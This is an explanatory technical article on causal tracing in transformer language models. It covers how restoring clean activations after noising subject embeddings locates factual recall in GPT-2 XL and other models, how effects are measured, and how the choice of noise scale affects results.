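# Causal tracing with noised subject embeddings: how it locates factual recall, and how far its results hold

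## How does causal tracing look for the place where a model recalls a fact?

Causal tracing is an experiment that measures which of a trained neural network's internal states can bring back a fact the network has lost. The experimenter first spoils the words that name the fact's subject, so that the network no longer gives the right answer. The experimenter then puts back internal states saved from an unspoiled run, usually one at a time, and records how much of the answer returns. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the version that spoils the subject with random noise. They ran it on GPT models, a family of language models that predict the next word of a text, and concluded that these models recall facts in one kind of module, in the middle layers, at the last piece of the subject's name. On their project page, they say they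 wanted to find such a location because it would make an opaque network easier to understand and might let developers correct a single wrong fact.

The experiment is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher overwrites activations in one run of a network with activations saved from another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) advise against the name "causal tracing" because some authors use it for many kinds of activation patching. They also remarked that researchers had made little recent use of the noise version. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses it, following the procedure of Meng and colleagues on 1,209 facts in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

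### Facts, tokens and layers

In the experiment, a fact is a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In one example from the project page, the subject is Megan Rapinoe, the relation is "plays sport professionally" and the object is soccer. The experimenter writes the subject and relation as a prompt and checks whether the model continues with the object. In the standard example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the answer is "Seattle". The experimenter can only use facts that the model completes correctly, because tracing disrupts a correct answer and then tries to restore it.

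A transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, splits this prompt into seven: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in" and "downtown". The first four name the subject, so "le" is the last subject token. Each token starts out as an embedding, a vector that encodes which token it is and where it stands, and then passes through 48 layers. The computation therefore forms a grid of 7 tokens by 48 layers, with a vector in each of its 336 cells. This vector is the residual state, written *h* with the token *i* below and the layer *l* above:

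$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Each layer adds two contributions, *a* and *m*, to each token's state. The attention module computes *a* from the previous layer's states at token *i* and earlier tokens, so it copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP module (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) computes *m* using only the sum of the token's own previous state and its new attention contribution.

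The model computes its prediction from a single cell, the state of the last token after the last layer. To predict "Seattle" after "downtown", it has to move information about the Space Needle from the subject tokens to that last token, and attention is the only module that can move information between tokens. Somewhere along this route, the model has to get from the tower's name to the city's name. Causal tracing looks for the cells along the route that already hold enough information to produce the answer.

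### The three runs on "The Space Needle is in downtown"

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt without intervention, and the experimenter saves all the residual states. The experimenter also saves the attention and MLP outputs separately if they will be restored in a later run. Arora (2023) repeated the example on GPT-2 XL in a public notebook, *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, and obtained a clean-run probability of 97.6% for "Seattle".

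The corrupted run uses the same seven tokens. Before the first layer, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The other three tokens, "is", "in" and "downtown", keep their clean embeddings. The model then recomputes every layer, and the noise affects these three tokens too because attention there draws on the noised subject. In Arora's notebook, the probability of "Seattle" fell to 2.6%, behind "Los" and "San". The ten most likely continuations also included Toronto, Chicago, Houston and Atlanta. The model evidently still had the relation, but the noise had removed the information about which landmark the sentence concerned. A trace of this prompt therefore follows the choice of city and reveals little about how the model works out that a city should come next.

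Arora starts the restored run from the same noised embeddings, fixing the random seed so that the restoration is the only difference between the two runs. The computation proceeds as in the corrupted run up to one chosen cell, say "le" after layer 15, where Arora overwrites the residual state with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes normally. The restored state can affect "le" in layers 16 to 48 and, through attention, the three tokens after it in those same layers. It cannot affect "The", "Space" or "Need", because tokens cannot attend to later ones, or anything in layers 1 to 15. All those cells keep their corrupted values. The cells that do change are computed partly from the clean state and partly from corrupted ones.

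Each restored run tests one cell, so a full map of the residual states for this prompt takes 336 runs. Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten different draws of noise for each text.

### Total effect and indirect effect

The total effect (TE) is the amount of probability that the corruption removes from the correct answer. The indirect effect (IE) of a state is the amount that restoring this state brings back. With P for the probability of the correct answer in each run,

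$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

In Arora's example, the total effect is about 0.95. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of the indirect effect over many prompts. Because prompts differ in length, the averages group tokens by their role in the sentence (last subject token, last token of the prompt) rather than by their position in the sequence.

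Some later work divides the indirect effect by the total effect. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, do this for each fact before they average, in a study that corrupts the prompt with a different subject instead of noise. On the normalised scale, 0 means that the restored state brought nothing back and 1 means that it brought back everything the corruption had taken. The two measures can give different impressions of the same data, as a calculation with invented numbers for one state in two prompts shows:

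| Invented example | Clean | Corrupted | Restored | TE | IE | IE / TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Prompt B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Mean | | | | 0.45 | 0.195 | 0.35 |

Prompt A supplies nine tenths of the plain AIE because the model was more confident about it to begin with. Normalising gives prompt B more weight, but when the corruption barely lowers the answer's probability, the divisor is close to zero and the ratio means little. Normalising also doesn't fully remove the influence of confidence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* sorted each model's facts into thirds by their clean probability. In all four models, the normalised peak was higher in the most confident third than in the least confident one (85.9% against 72.6% in the LLaMA model, for example), though it stayed in the same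 place.

Measuring effects in probabilities adds a further complication. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts these scores nonlinearly into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. A state that raises the right answer's logit by the same amount in two prompts may therefore look negligible in one and decisive in the other. The two researchers prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, though they warn that this difference can rise merely because a patch lowers the wrong answer's logit.

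### The origin in mediation analysis

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's effect travels through some intermediate variable, the mediator. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), uses the case of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin has its own influence on the disease. To isolate the effect that runs through the aspirin, Pearl proposes to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. In his notation, with *x* for treatment, *x\** for no treatment, *Z* for the mediator and *Y* for the outcome, the indirect effect is

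$$\text{NIE} = E\left(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\right) - E\left(Y_{x^*}\right)$$

Causal tracing has the same form. The treatment is the clean subject, and its absence is the noised subject. The mediator is one residual state, and the outcome is the probability of "Seattle". The restored run gives the first term, since the subject is noised and only the mediator has the value it would have had with the clean subject.

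In medicine the first term is hard to measure, because nobody can find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated without treating that patient, who then no longer counts as untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, observed that networks avoid this problem, since a researcher can run the same sentence under both conditions and combine the results. They brought the method to language models in a study of gender bias. In their illustration, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that". When they changed "nurse" to "man", the figures became 31.5% and 2.4%. To find out which parts of the model carried the change, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set single neurons to the values they take for "man". They did the same for attention heads (the parallel units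 of an attention module) on sentences in which the pronoun changed. In the smallest standard GPT-2 model, 10 of the 144 heads reproduced the effect of changing all of them. Meng and colleagues followed the same logic, but used a noised subject as the baseline and whole state vectors as the mediators.

Pearl's theorem lets us read an indirect effect as a share of the total effect only in a linear system, where direct and indirect effects add up to the total. A transformer is not linear, though Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the two roughly added up to the total for gender bias. Meng and colleagues left out the direct effect, which bypasses the chosen state, because they found it too noisy to be informative. The indirect effects along one row of the grid can also add up to far more than the total effect, because the state of "le" after layer 16 contains the state after layer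 15, and restoring either one may recover the answer through the same information.

### Enough to restore the answer, or needed for it?

A high indirect effect shows that one clean state is enough to restore some or all of the answer while the other inputs to the later computation stay corrupted. To test whether the model needs that state in normal operation, a researcher does the opposite, putting a corrupted state into a clean run and checking whether this disrupts the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric, and use two simple circuits to show why.

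If a model needs both components A and B to produce the answer, restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted. The trace would therefore assign an effect of zero to two components that are both necessary. If either component is enough on its own, restoring either one brings the answer back, so the trace shows an effect for both. Yet damaging just one of them in a clean run would do no harm, because the other is still enough to produce the answer.

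Their third example is closer to recall. A hypothetical model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output recovers "Prize". Restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron also needs the embedding of "Peace", which is still corrupted. The trace therefore misses the head, even though the neuron depends on it. If restoring a state recovers little of the answer, that is only weak evidence that nothing relevant happens there.

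### Restoring a state and restoring a contribution

Two different things can go back into a cell, and accounts of causal tracing often run them together. One is the residual state, the other is the output of a single module. The equation for the grid, applied layer by layer, shows how far apart they are:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\right)$$

After layer 15, the state of "le" is a sum of 31 vectors: the embedding, 15 attention contributions and 15 MLP contributions. Restoring the state returns the whole sum to its clean value, while restoring only layer 15's MLP contribution replaces one term and leaves the other 30 at their corrupted values.

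A strong effect for the state therefore shows that the information is present at that token by layer 15, though it may have arrived in any earlier layer. Restoring the last token's state after the last layer recovers the clean prediction completely, as Meng and colleagues note, because the model computes its output from that state alone. Near that corner of the grid, a strong effect is almost certain however the model recalls the fact. Restoring an early state at a subject token can instead have a weak effect however recall works. For example, the clean embedding of "le" restores only a word ending that many names share, while "Space" and "Need" remain noised and attention at "le" keeps drawing on their corrupted states.

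Restoring a module's contribution helps show which module wrote the information, but the module computed that contribution in the clean run, so it also reflects whatever earlier layers had already worked out. Heimersheim and Nanda note that, in general, a component patched in a late layer has had clean versions of everything before it. If restoring an MLP output recovers "Seattle", that output was enough to produce the answer, but an earlier module may have done the decisive work of finding the city.

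Meng and colleagues restored residual states one vector at a time, but they restored MLP or attention outputs in ten adjacent layers together because they found that restoring a single module's output generally had a negligible effect. Arora's notebook uses the same settings. A cell in a map of states therefore represents a different intervention from a cell in a map of modules, so the heights of their peaks are not directly comparable.

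## What did the first traces of GPT-2 XL show?

In their main experiment, Meng and colleagues averaged the traces of 1,000 factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Two regions of the grid had strong effects. The late site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was expected from the architecture. The early site, in the middle layers at the last subject token, was new, and it is the basis for the claim about where GPT models recall facts.

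### The 1,000 prompts

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that the same researchers built to test edits to a model's knowledge. Each relation has sentence templates with a gap for the subject, such as "{} plays the sport of". Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue these sentences, always taking the most likely next token, and kept the texts in which the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word in the continuation. The prompt for the trace was everything before the object, including any words the model had added. For example, if a template ended with "is in" and the model continued with "downtown Seattle", the prompt would include "downtown". They drew 1,000 of the kept texts at random.

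This test of knowledge is lenient because it requires only that the right answer be the model's first choice, which can still have a low probability. The right answer's mean probability over the 1,000 prompts was 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject, with ten draws for each prompt, lowered it to 8.47%. The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. In Arora's run of the Space Needle prompt, the effect was about 95 points, five times as large, so the usual illustration of the method is a much clearer case than the typical prompt in the sample.

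The right answer also kept almost a third of its original probability after corruption, because the model still had the wording of the relation and whatever the noise left of the name. Tracing can only locate the source of the probability that the noise removed.

### The early site and the late site

Restoring a single residual state, the one at layer 15 for the last subject token, raised the probability of the answer by 8.7 percentage points on average. That is 47% of the average total effect. This percentage is a ratio of two means, so prompts that the model answers confidently count for more. Layers are numbered from 0 to 47, so layer 15 is the sixteenth, a third of the way through the model.

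Restoring the MLP outputs of ten adjacent layers together at the last subject token gave an effect of 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs in the same way gave 1.6. These two figures can be compared with each other but not with the 8.7 points from restoring a single state. The MLP effect peaked in the window centred on layer 17 (layers 13 to 22).

At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger role. Restoring it had the strongest effect in a window centred on layer 32, where it raised the answer's probability by about 8.0 points, to 16.5%. At both sites, Meng and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals around the averages separated the peak from the layers where the effect was weak.

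"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" calls the late site, the strong states at the end of the prompt, unsurprising. The model makes its prediction from the last token, so attention has to bring the subject's information there. Almost any account of recall would therefore imply strong states at that token and useful attention outputs in somewhat earlier layers.

Restoring one vector, at the end of the name, was enough to recover a large part of the answer. Nothing in the architecture requires such an early site. GPT-2 XL could have waited until "downtown" to combine the pieces of the name and work out the city. Restoring that one vector would then have achieved little, because the other pieces of the name would still have been noisy.

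This vector also can't depend on the words after "le", which could be about the tower's height or its architect. Whatever the vector holds must therefore be useful for many possible questions about the Space Needle, at least in prompts that put the subject before the relation.

The effect at the subject token fades in later layers because restoring a clean state there can only help if attention then carries its information to the end of the prompt. After the layers that do this, restoration comes too late. The order of the two sites is consistent with such a transfer, since the effect peaks around layers 15 to 17 at the subject token and around layer 32 for attention at the last token.

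An independent trace of a single prompt, in the Alignment Forum post *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, shows much the same pattern. The prompt was "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", and adding noise to "Eiffel" lowered the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1. Restoring clean states helped most at the last token of "Eiffel", around layers 10 to 20, and at the prompt's final token, from about layer 30.

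In that trace, "tower" stayed clean, so the early site appeared at the end of the noised word rather than at the end of the full name. The early site could therefore just mark the last corrupted token. Meng and colleagues had tested for this by also corrupting the token after the subject. The effects shrank somewhat but remained concentrated at the last subject token.

### An inconsistency in the published numbers

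The appendix reports the same results as restored probabilities instead of effects. To get the effect, we subtract the mean probability in the corrupted runs, 8.47%, from the restored probability. The table lists both.

| Restored | Place | Mean probability after restoring there | Mean effect there | Mean of each prompt's best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 15.0% | 8.7 points as reported, 6.5 by subtraction | 19.5% |
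| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 15.0% | 6.6 points | 23.6% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | 16.5% | 8.0 points by subtraction | 19.4% |

The figures in the first row are inconsistent. If restoring the layer-15 state raises the probability to 15.0%, the average effect is about 6.5 points. An effect of 8.7 points would require a restored probability of about 17.2%. Rounding can't explain a two-point gap. A difference in samples also seems an unlikely explanation, because the clean and corrupted means in the appendix agree with the total effect in the main text.

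For single states, the conference paper gives 8.7 points in the main text and 15.0% in the appendix. The revised version of January 2023 has the same mismatch. For the MLP windows, the appendix's 15.0% agrees with the main text's 6.6 points. Someone may have copied the MLP figure into the appendix's sentence about single states, or failed to update that sentence after a new run, but neither version explains the mismatch.

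The discrepancy affects the size of the effect at the early site, but not the site's position. One state accounts for 47% of the total effect if the figure is 8.7 points, and 35% if it is 6.5. The lower figure would also make the effect of a single state about equal to that of a window of ten MLP outputs. The main text of both versions gives 8.7 points, but anyone who quotes that figure should treat it as uncertain by about two points.

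### Averages at a fixed place and averages of the best place

The last column of the table answers a different question from the others. For the 8.7 points, the researchers fixed one place, layer 15 at the last subject token, and averaged its effect over all the prompts. For the 19.5%, they first found the most effective layer at that token separately for each prompt, and then averaged those maxima. The second procedure can never give a lower result than the first. With *c* for the place of the restoration,

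$$\text{mean over prompts of } \max_c \text{IE}_c \;\geq\; \max_c \left(\text{mean over prompts of } \text{IE}_c\right)$$

If one prompt gains 10 points from layer 12 and 2 from layer 20, while another gains 2 from layer 12 and 10 from layer 20, the mean effect at either layer is 6 points, but the mean of each prompt's largest effect is 10. Such a gap can partly reflect real differences between facts. Part of it is also chance, because each measured effect depends on the noise draws, and picking the highest of 48 values favours those that the noise happened to raise.

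For MLP windows, the gap between the best window in each text and a fixed window is large. Meng and colleagues remark that in an individual text some run of MLP outputs typically "nearly restores the original prediction value". The best runs give a mean probability of 23.6%, against the clean 27.0%, and recover about 82% of the total effect. The fixed window around layer 17 recovers only about 35%.

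The higher figure shows that a useful run of MLP outputs usually exists somewhere in the text, but not that it lies at the early site. The difference between 23.6% for MLP runs and 19.5% for single states also doesn't show that the runs carry more information. Each run contained ten outputs, and the search for the best run seems to have covered the whole text, while the search for the best state covered one token.

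### Comparison with integrated gradients

Gradient methods are another way to look for important states. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a state changed by a tiny amount. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a baseline value to the state's actual value. Meng and colleagues applied integrated gradients to hidden states and module outputs, using 50 steps along the path, and plotted the size of the result for each cell. The maps were scattered and did not show the importance of the last subject token or the role of the middle MLP modules. The researchers concluded that causal tracing is more informative than gradient methods of this kind.

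The published comparison consists of maps for five prompts, and a later result suggests that the conclusion is too broad. *Locating Factual Knowledge in GPT-2*, a tutorial for the Inseq software library, scores how much each part of an input contributes to the output at all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. It scores the contrast between a true and a false answer, such as "Madrid" and "Paris" after "The capital of Spain is". Its example plots also point to intermediate layers at the last subject token. The scattered maps may therefore have come from how Meng and colleagues used gradients, which was to score one answer alone. The tutorial's few examples give modest support for the early site, and its method adds no noise to the subject.

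### The localized factual association hypothesis

Meng and colleagues used the traces to propose how the model recalls a fact. In their account, each MLP module in the middle layers receives a vector that encodes the subject and outputs properties of that subject that the model memorised in training. These outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the prompt's last token. Their localized factual association hypothesis therefore places a fact in the MLP modules of a specific range of middle layers, as they process the subject's last token.

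The traces give their most direct evidence about which token matters, because the researchers restored states at every token in the same way and could compare the results. This finding is an average, though, and in some prompts an earlier word of the name matters more.

At the early site, MLP modules had a larger effect than attention (6.6 versus 1.6 points), and a further trace with the MLP path severed also favours MLP modules. These results don't show whether the modules add "Seattle" itself or a fuller description of the tower from which later modules derive the city.

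The layer range is approximate. A peak at layer 17 means that the window from layer 13 to layer 22 had the largest average effect, and the measurement does not isolate any single layer within that window.

The late site gives similarly limited support for the last step of the account. Restoring attention outputs at the end of the prompt helps to restore the answer, as it should if attention copies information from the subject. But this doesn't show which token the information came from, so the copying from the last subject token is inferred from the two sites together.

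Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. If so, the peaks at layers 15 and 17 have no special significance. The conjecture relies on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect on behaviour. That work studied BERT, which fills in masked words, whereas GPT-2 XL predicts the next word. The traces can't test the conjecture, because they never move a fact from one layer to another.

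The traces can show which activations are enough to bring a fact back, but not where the model stores it. The weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine what each module computes, are identical in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. Only the activations differ. The claim that particular MLP weights contain a fact therefore needs separate evidence. Meng and colleagues drew this distinction and ran a second experiment, in which they tried to write a new fact into the weights of a single middle-layer MLP module.

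## How much noise is needed, and what does it do to the subject?

The experimenter must first choose how much noise to add to the subject. If the noise is too weak, the model still answers correctly about the Space Needle, so there is nothing to restore. The standard setting is three standard deviations of the token embeddings, and researchers still used it in 2026. But their descriptions differ on which embeddings to measure, and few have published experiments that vary the multiple.

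### Which number, and measured on what

Meng and colleagues write the noise as N(0; ν) with ν = 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Arora's code treats ν as a standard deviation, although the second entry in this notation is usually a variance. The code multiplies draws from a standard normal distribution by 0.1346, so the embeddings of GPT-2 XL have a standard deviation of about 0.045. If 0.1346 were a variance, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.367, more than eight times that of the embeddings. Treating ν as a variance would also scale the noise inconsistently across models. Doubling every embedding in a model should double the noise, but the noise would grow only by a factor of 1.4. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* avoids the ambiguity by writing N(0, ν²).

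Setting the noise to "three standard deviations" doesn't fully specify it, because papers estimate σ from different embeddings. Meng and colleagues sampled embeddings "over a body of text", which could mean ordinary prose or a list of subjects. The 2026 study of masked diffusion models uses the subjects' tokens and estimates σ separately for each model. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's whole embedding matrix. These choices can give different values of σ, because every vocabulary entry appears once in the matrix, including fragments that rarely occur, while common tokens appear many times in a text.

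Few papers report the resulting noise value. Meng and colleagues give values for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, openly available models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, and say that they adjusted the noise to match the size of the embeddings. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a value of 0.094 and cites Meng and colleagues for it. The last column below is based on the assumption that each value is three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

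| Source | Model | Standard deviation of the noise | Implied standard deviation of the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora | GPT-2 XL | 0.1346 | 0.045 |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-NeoX | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-J | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Hase and colleagues | mainly GPT-J | 0.094 | 0.031 |

If Hase and colleagues used 0.094 on GPT-J, their noise was almost four times as strong as that of Meng and colleagues, or about 11 standard deviations of the embeddings. On GPT-2 XL, 0.094 would be about 2.1 standard deviations by Arora's constant, which is weaker than the usual setting.

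Hase and colleagues' example is consistent with very strong noise. The probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" falls from 0.923 to 0.001, whereas Arora's corrupted run left a probability of 0.026. But the prompts differ, and a single prompt can't establish how strong the noise was. Comparing results from the two research groups requires first checking which noise value each experiment used.

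### The angle between a clean and a noised embedding

Raw noise levels are hard to compare across models, since 0.1346 in GPT-2 XL and 0.025 in GPT-J may be equally strong relative to the embeddings. The cosine of the angle between the clean and noised embeddings is a better measure. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

We can estimate this cosine under three simplifying assumptions: the components of an embedding average zero, the noise is independent of the embedding, and the position vector that GPT-2 adds to each token plays no role. Let the embedding *e* have *d* components with standard deviation σ, and let the noise *ε* have standard deviation *k*σ. The squared length of *e* is then about *d*σ², and that of the noise is about *k*²*d*σ². With many components, the noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so their squared lengths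 add up:

$$\cos(e,\, e+\varepsilon) \approx \frac{|e|^2}{|e|\,|e+\varepsilon|} \approx \frac{d\sigma^2}{\sqrt{d\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{(1+k^2)\,d\sigma^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

| Noise scale, in standard deviations of the embeddings | Cosine with the clean embedding | Angle | Length relative to the clean embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 63° | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 72° | 3.2 |
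| 4 | 0.24 | 76° | 4.1 |

The cosine falls quickly at first and then levels off. Raising the noise from zero to one standard deviation turns the vector by 45 degrees, while raising it from three to four adds only about 4 degrees.

The cosine depends on the ratio of noise to embedding, and layer normalisation makes that ratio matter more than the noise's raw size. Before a transformer module reads a token's state, the model rescales the state to a standard size. At three standard deviations, the noised embedding is 3.2 times as long as the clean one, so rescaling shrinks the clean part to about 0.32 of its usual size, and noise makes up most of the rest. Multiplying both the embeddings and the noise by ten would give the first module the same input.

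Rescaling affects only the copy of the state that each module receives. The state passed from layer to layer keeps its excess length, so the early modules add outputs of ordinary size to a vector that is far longer than usual. Such states are unlike any the model processed in training, which is one of the main objections to using noise to corrupt the subject.

The calculation assumes an embedding of average length. Every subject token receives noise of the same strength, so the noise changes the direction of a short embedding more than that of a long one. At three standard deviations, the cosine is only 0.16 for an embedding half the average length, compared with 0.55 for one twice the average length. The noise may therefore damage one token in a name much more than another.

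### The name is still there in principle

A cosine of 0.32 is high for vectors with 1,600 components, the size of GPT-2 XL's embeddings. The cosine between two random vectors of that size is typically within 0.025 of zero, so the noised embedding remains much closer to the original than to an unrelated vector.

Suppose someone tried to identify the noised token by taking the dot product of its vector with every embedding in the vocabulary. On the same assumptions, the right token would score about 1,600σ². An unrelated token would score zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 126σ², and the highest-scoring of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 unrelated tokens would be a little over four standard deviations above zero. The right token would be almost 13 above, so the lookup would easily identify it. Real embeddings are less favourable to this lookup, because related tokens have similar embeddings,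 but the calculation shows that the usual noise leaves the name in the vector while making it hard to read for a network that learned from clean embeddings.

The strength of the corruption therefore depends on both the noise and the model. A model that tolerates distorted input may recover part of the name when another can't, even if both receive noise at three standard deviations. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that the gap between clean and corrupted probabilities varied widely across its models, although the researchers had calibrated the noise to each one. Because of this variation, they normalised the indirect effects.

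### The original tests of other kinds of noise

Meng and colleagues tried several alternatives on GPT-2 XL. With noise at one standard deviation, the average total effect was so small that differences between states could not be discerned. The model could evidently still identify most subjects from the noised embeddings, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the originals. This sets a practical lower limit on the noise, but it doesn't show whether precise measurements of such small effects would put the early site in the same place.

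They also replaced the Gaussian noise with noise drawn evenly from the range between minus three and plus three standard deviations. The effects were large enough to trace, though smaller than with Gaussian noise. This looks like a test of the distribution's shape, but the strength changed as well. A uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.7\sigma$$

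which gives a cosine of 0.50 instead of 0.32. The lower strength probably explains most of the difference. A module computes weighted sums over 1,600 components, and such sums come out nearly Gaussian whether the individual components are Gaussian or uniform. To test the shape alone, the researchers would have needed a range of about plus or minus 5.2 standard deviations.

Another variant drew vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. This matched noise is stronger in the directions where real embeddings vary more, whereas the standard noise is equally strong in every direction. The matched noise gave smaller total effects than the standard noise, but they were still large enough for tracing.

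Meng and colleagues do not make clear whether they added these vectors to the subject's embeddings or replaced the embeddings with them. They write that they "draw noise" from the matched distribution, which suggests addition. If so, the noise had a strength of only about one standard deviation, at which ordinary noise had been too weak. The matched noise could still have worked because it is concentrated in the directions that distinguish one token from another.

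Meng and colleagues found a smaller total effect with these vectors than with the standard noise. We might expect a larger effect if the vectors replaced the embeddings, since nothing of the name would remain, but a vector resembling an ordinary token may disturb the rest of the sentence less than a vector three times the normal length.

If the noise replaces the subject embeddings, the traces work even with the name completely gone, which is strong evidence that they don't depend on remaining information about the subject. If the noise is added to the embeddings, two kinds of noise with the same overall standard deviation do very different amounts of damage, so a single number can't describe the corruption.

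The test that also adds noise to the first token after the subject is the most informative about location. The early site stayed at the last subject token, and MLP modules were still prominent there. If the site only marked where the noise ended, it would have moved one token to the right. The effects were somewhat smaller, and Meng and colleagues suggest this is because the model processed the relation less well when its first word was noisy.

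### Does slightly weaker noise let the model recover?

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that whether noise corruption works depends heavily on its strength. If the noise is only slightly weaker than in the original experiment, they write, the model can still recover the right completion. This would be a serious weakness, because a small change in how researchers measure σ could then decide whether the experiment works.

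For evidence, they cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compares noise with subject swaps in GPT-2 XL and other models. It also varies the measure of the effect, the number of layers restored together and which tokens are corrupted. But the noise is three standard deviations in every task, including factual recall and arithmetic, so the paper reports no run with slightly weaker noise. Nanda is an author of both texts, so the warning may rest on experiments that Zhang and Nanda left out. The best published support for it is the earlier finding that one standard deviation, a third of the usual strength, is too little.

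### A sweep over four noise scales

Lu and colleagues varied the noise in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a much more recent model than GPT-2 XL. Each of its layers has 128 small MLP modules, called experts, and uses only eight of them for each token. The researchers measured the logit of the true object minus the logit of a chosen false one. In their main experiment, with noise at three standard deviations, they had singled out one expert in layer 44 whose clean contribution at the last token of the prompt helped restore this difference. They then repeated the test with the same expert on 128 facts at four noise scales.

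| Noise scale | Average fall in the logit difference | Average recovery from the expert, with 95% interval | Recovery as a share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.17) | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.41 (0.28 to 0.55) | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.61) | 8.0% |

The last column is calculated from the two averages and is not in the paper. The damage nearly quadruples between one and two standard deviations and then levels off, much as the cosine does. In terms of odds, noise at one standard deviation typically makes the true object about 3.5 times less likely relative to the false one. The factor is about 135 at two standard deviations and about 300 at three.

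On average, cutting the noise by a third from its usual level reduces the effect by only 14%. The warning about slightly weaker noise therefore doesn't apply to this model's average behaviour, although the model may still suddenly recall individual facts when the noise drops.

Stronger noise creates a larger gap to restore, but the expert restores about 8% of it at every scale. If other states behaved the same way, the noise scale would change the height of a trace but not its shape, and normalised effects would be comparable across scales. At one standard deviation, though, the interval around the expert's recovery is so wide that the true share could be 3% or 13%. Meng and colleagues had the same difficulty with weak noise.

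The sample is biased towards the usual noise level of three standard deviations. Lu and colleagues kept only facts for which this noise lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5, so the sweep excluded facts that it affects less. They had also chosen the layer and the expert at that noise level. The result may therefore be steadier than it would be for an unselected set of facts.

The sweep also doesn't test the early site, because the expert acts at the last token of the prompt, after attention has brought information there. The noise scale could change the map at the last subject token. Under strong noise, restoring the early state of "le" recovers little of the answer while "Space" and "Need" stay noisy. Under weaker noise, the model might get enough information from those two tokens to complete the name once "le" is clean. Restoring "le" in an early layer would then recover much of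 the answer, and the early site would extend towards the first layers. To check this, a researcher would have to repeat the full map at several noise scales.

### What to report with a trace

A trace is easier to judge and repeat if the report gives the noise as a number, its multiple of σ, and the set of embeddings used to compute σ. The puzzle over 0.094 arose when one of these was missing.

A study should also state how many noise draws it used for each prompt. Meng and colleagues used ten, and Lu and colleagues used one. When embeddings have 1,600 components, almost all draws at three standard deviations leave an average embedding with a cosine of about 0.28 to 0.36 with the original. The draws are therefore about equally strong, but they push the embedding in different directions, and the model may process the subject as something different each time. One draw per fact can be enough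 for an average over many facts, but it is weak evidence about any single fact.

Readers also need the total effect, ideally as a distribution over prompts, because an average can hide facts that the noise barely affected. Researchers who discard such facts should say how many they removed. Lu and colleagues went through 390 records to find 256 usable ones for Qwen3, and 581 to find the same number for Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model. Their filter also required a single-token object and a clear preference for the true object in the clean run, so these counts don't show how often the noise failed.

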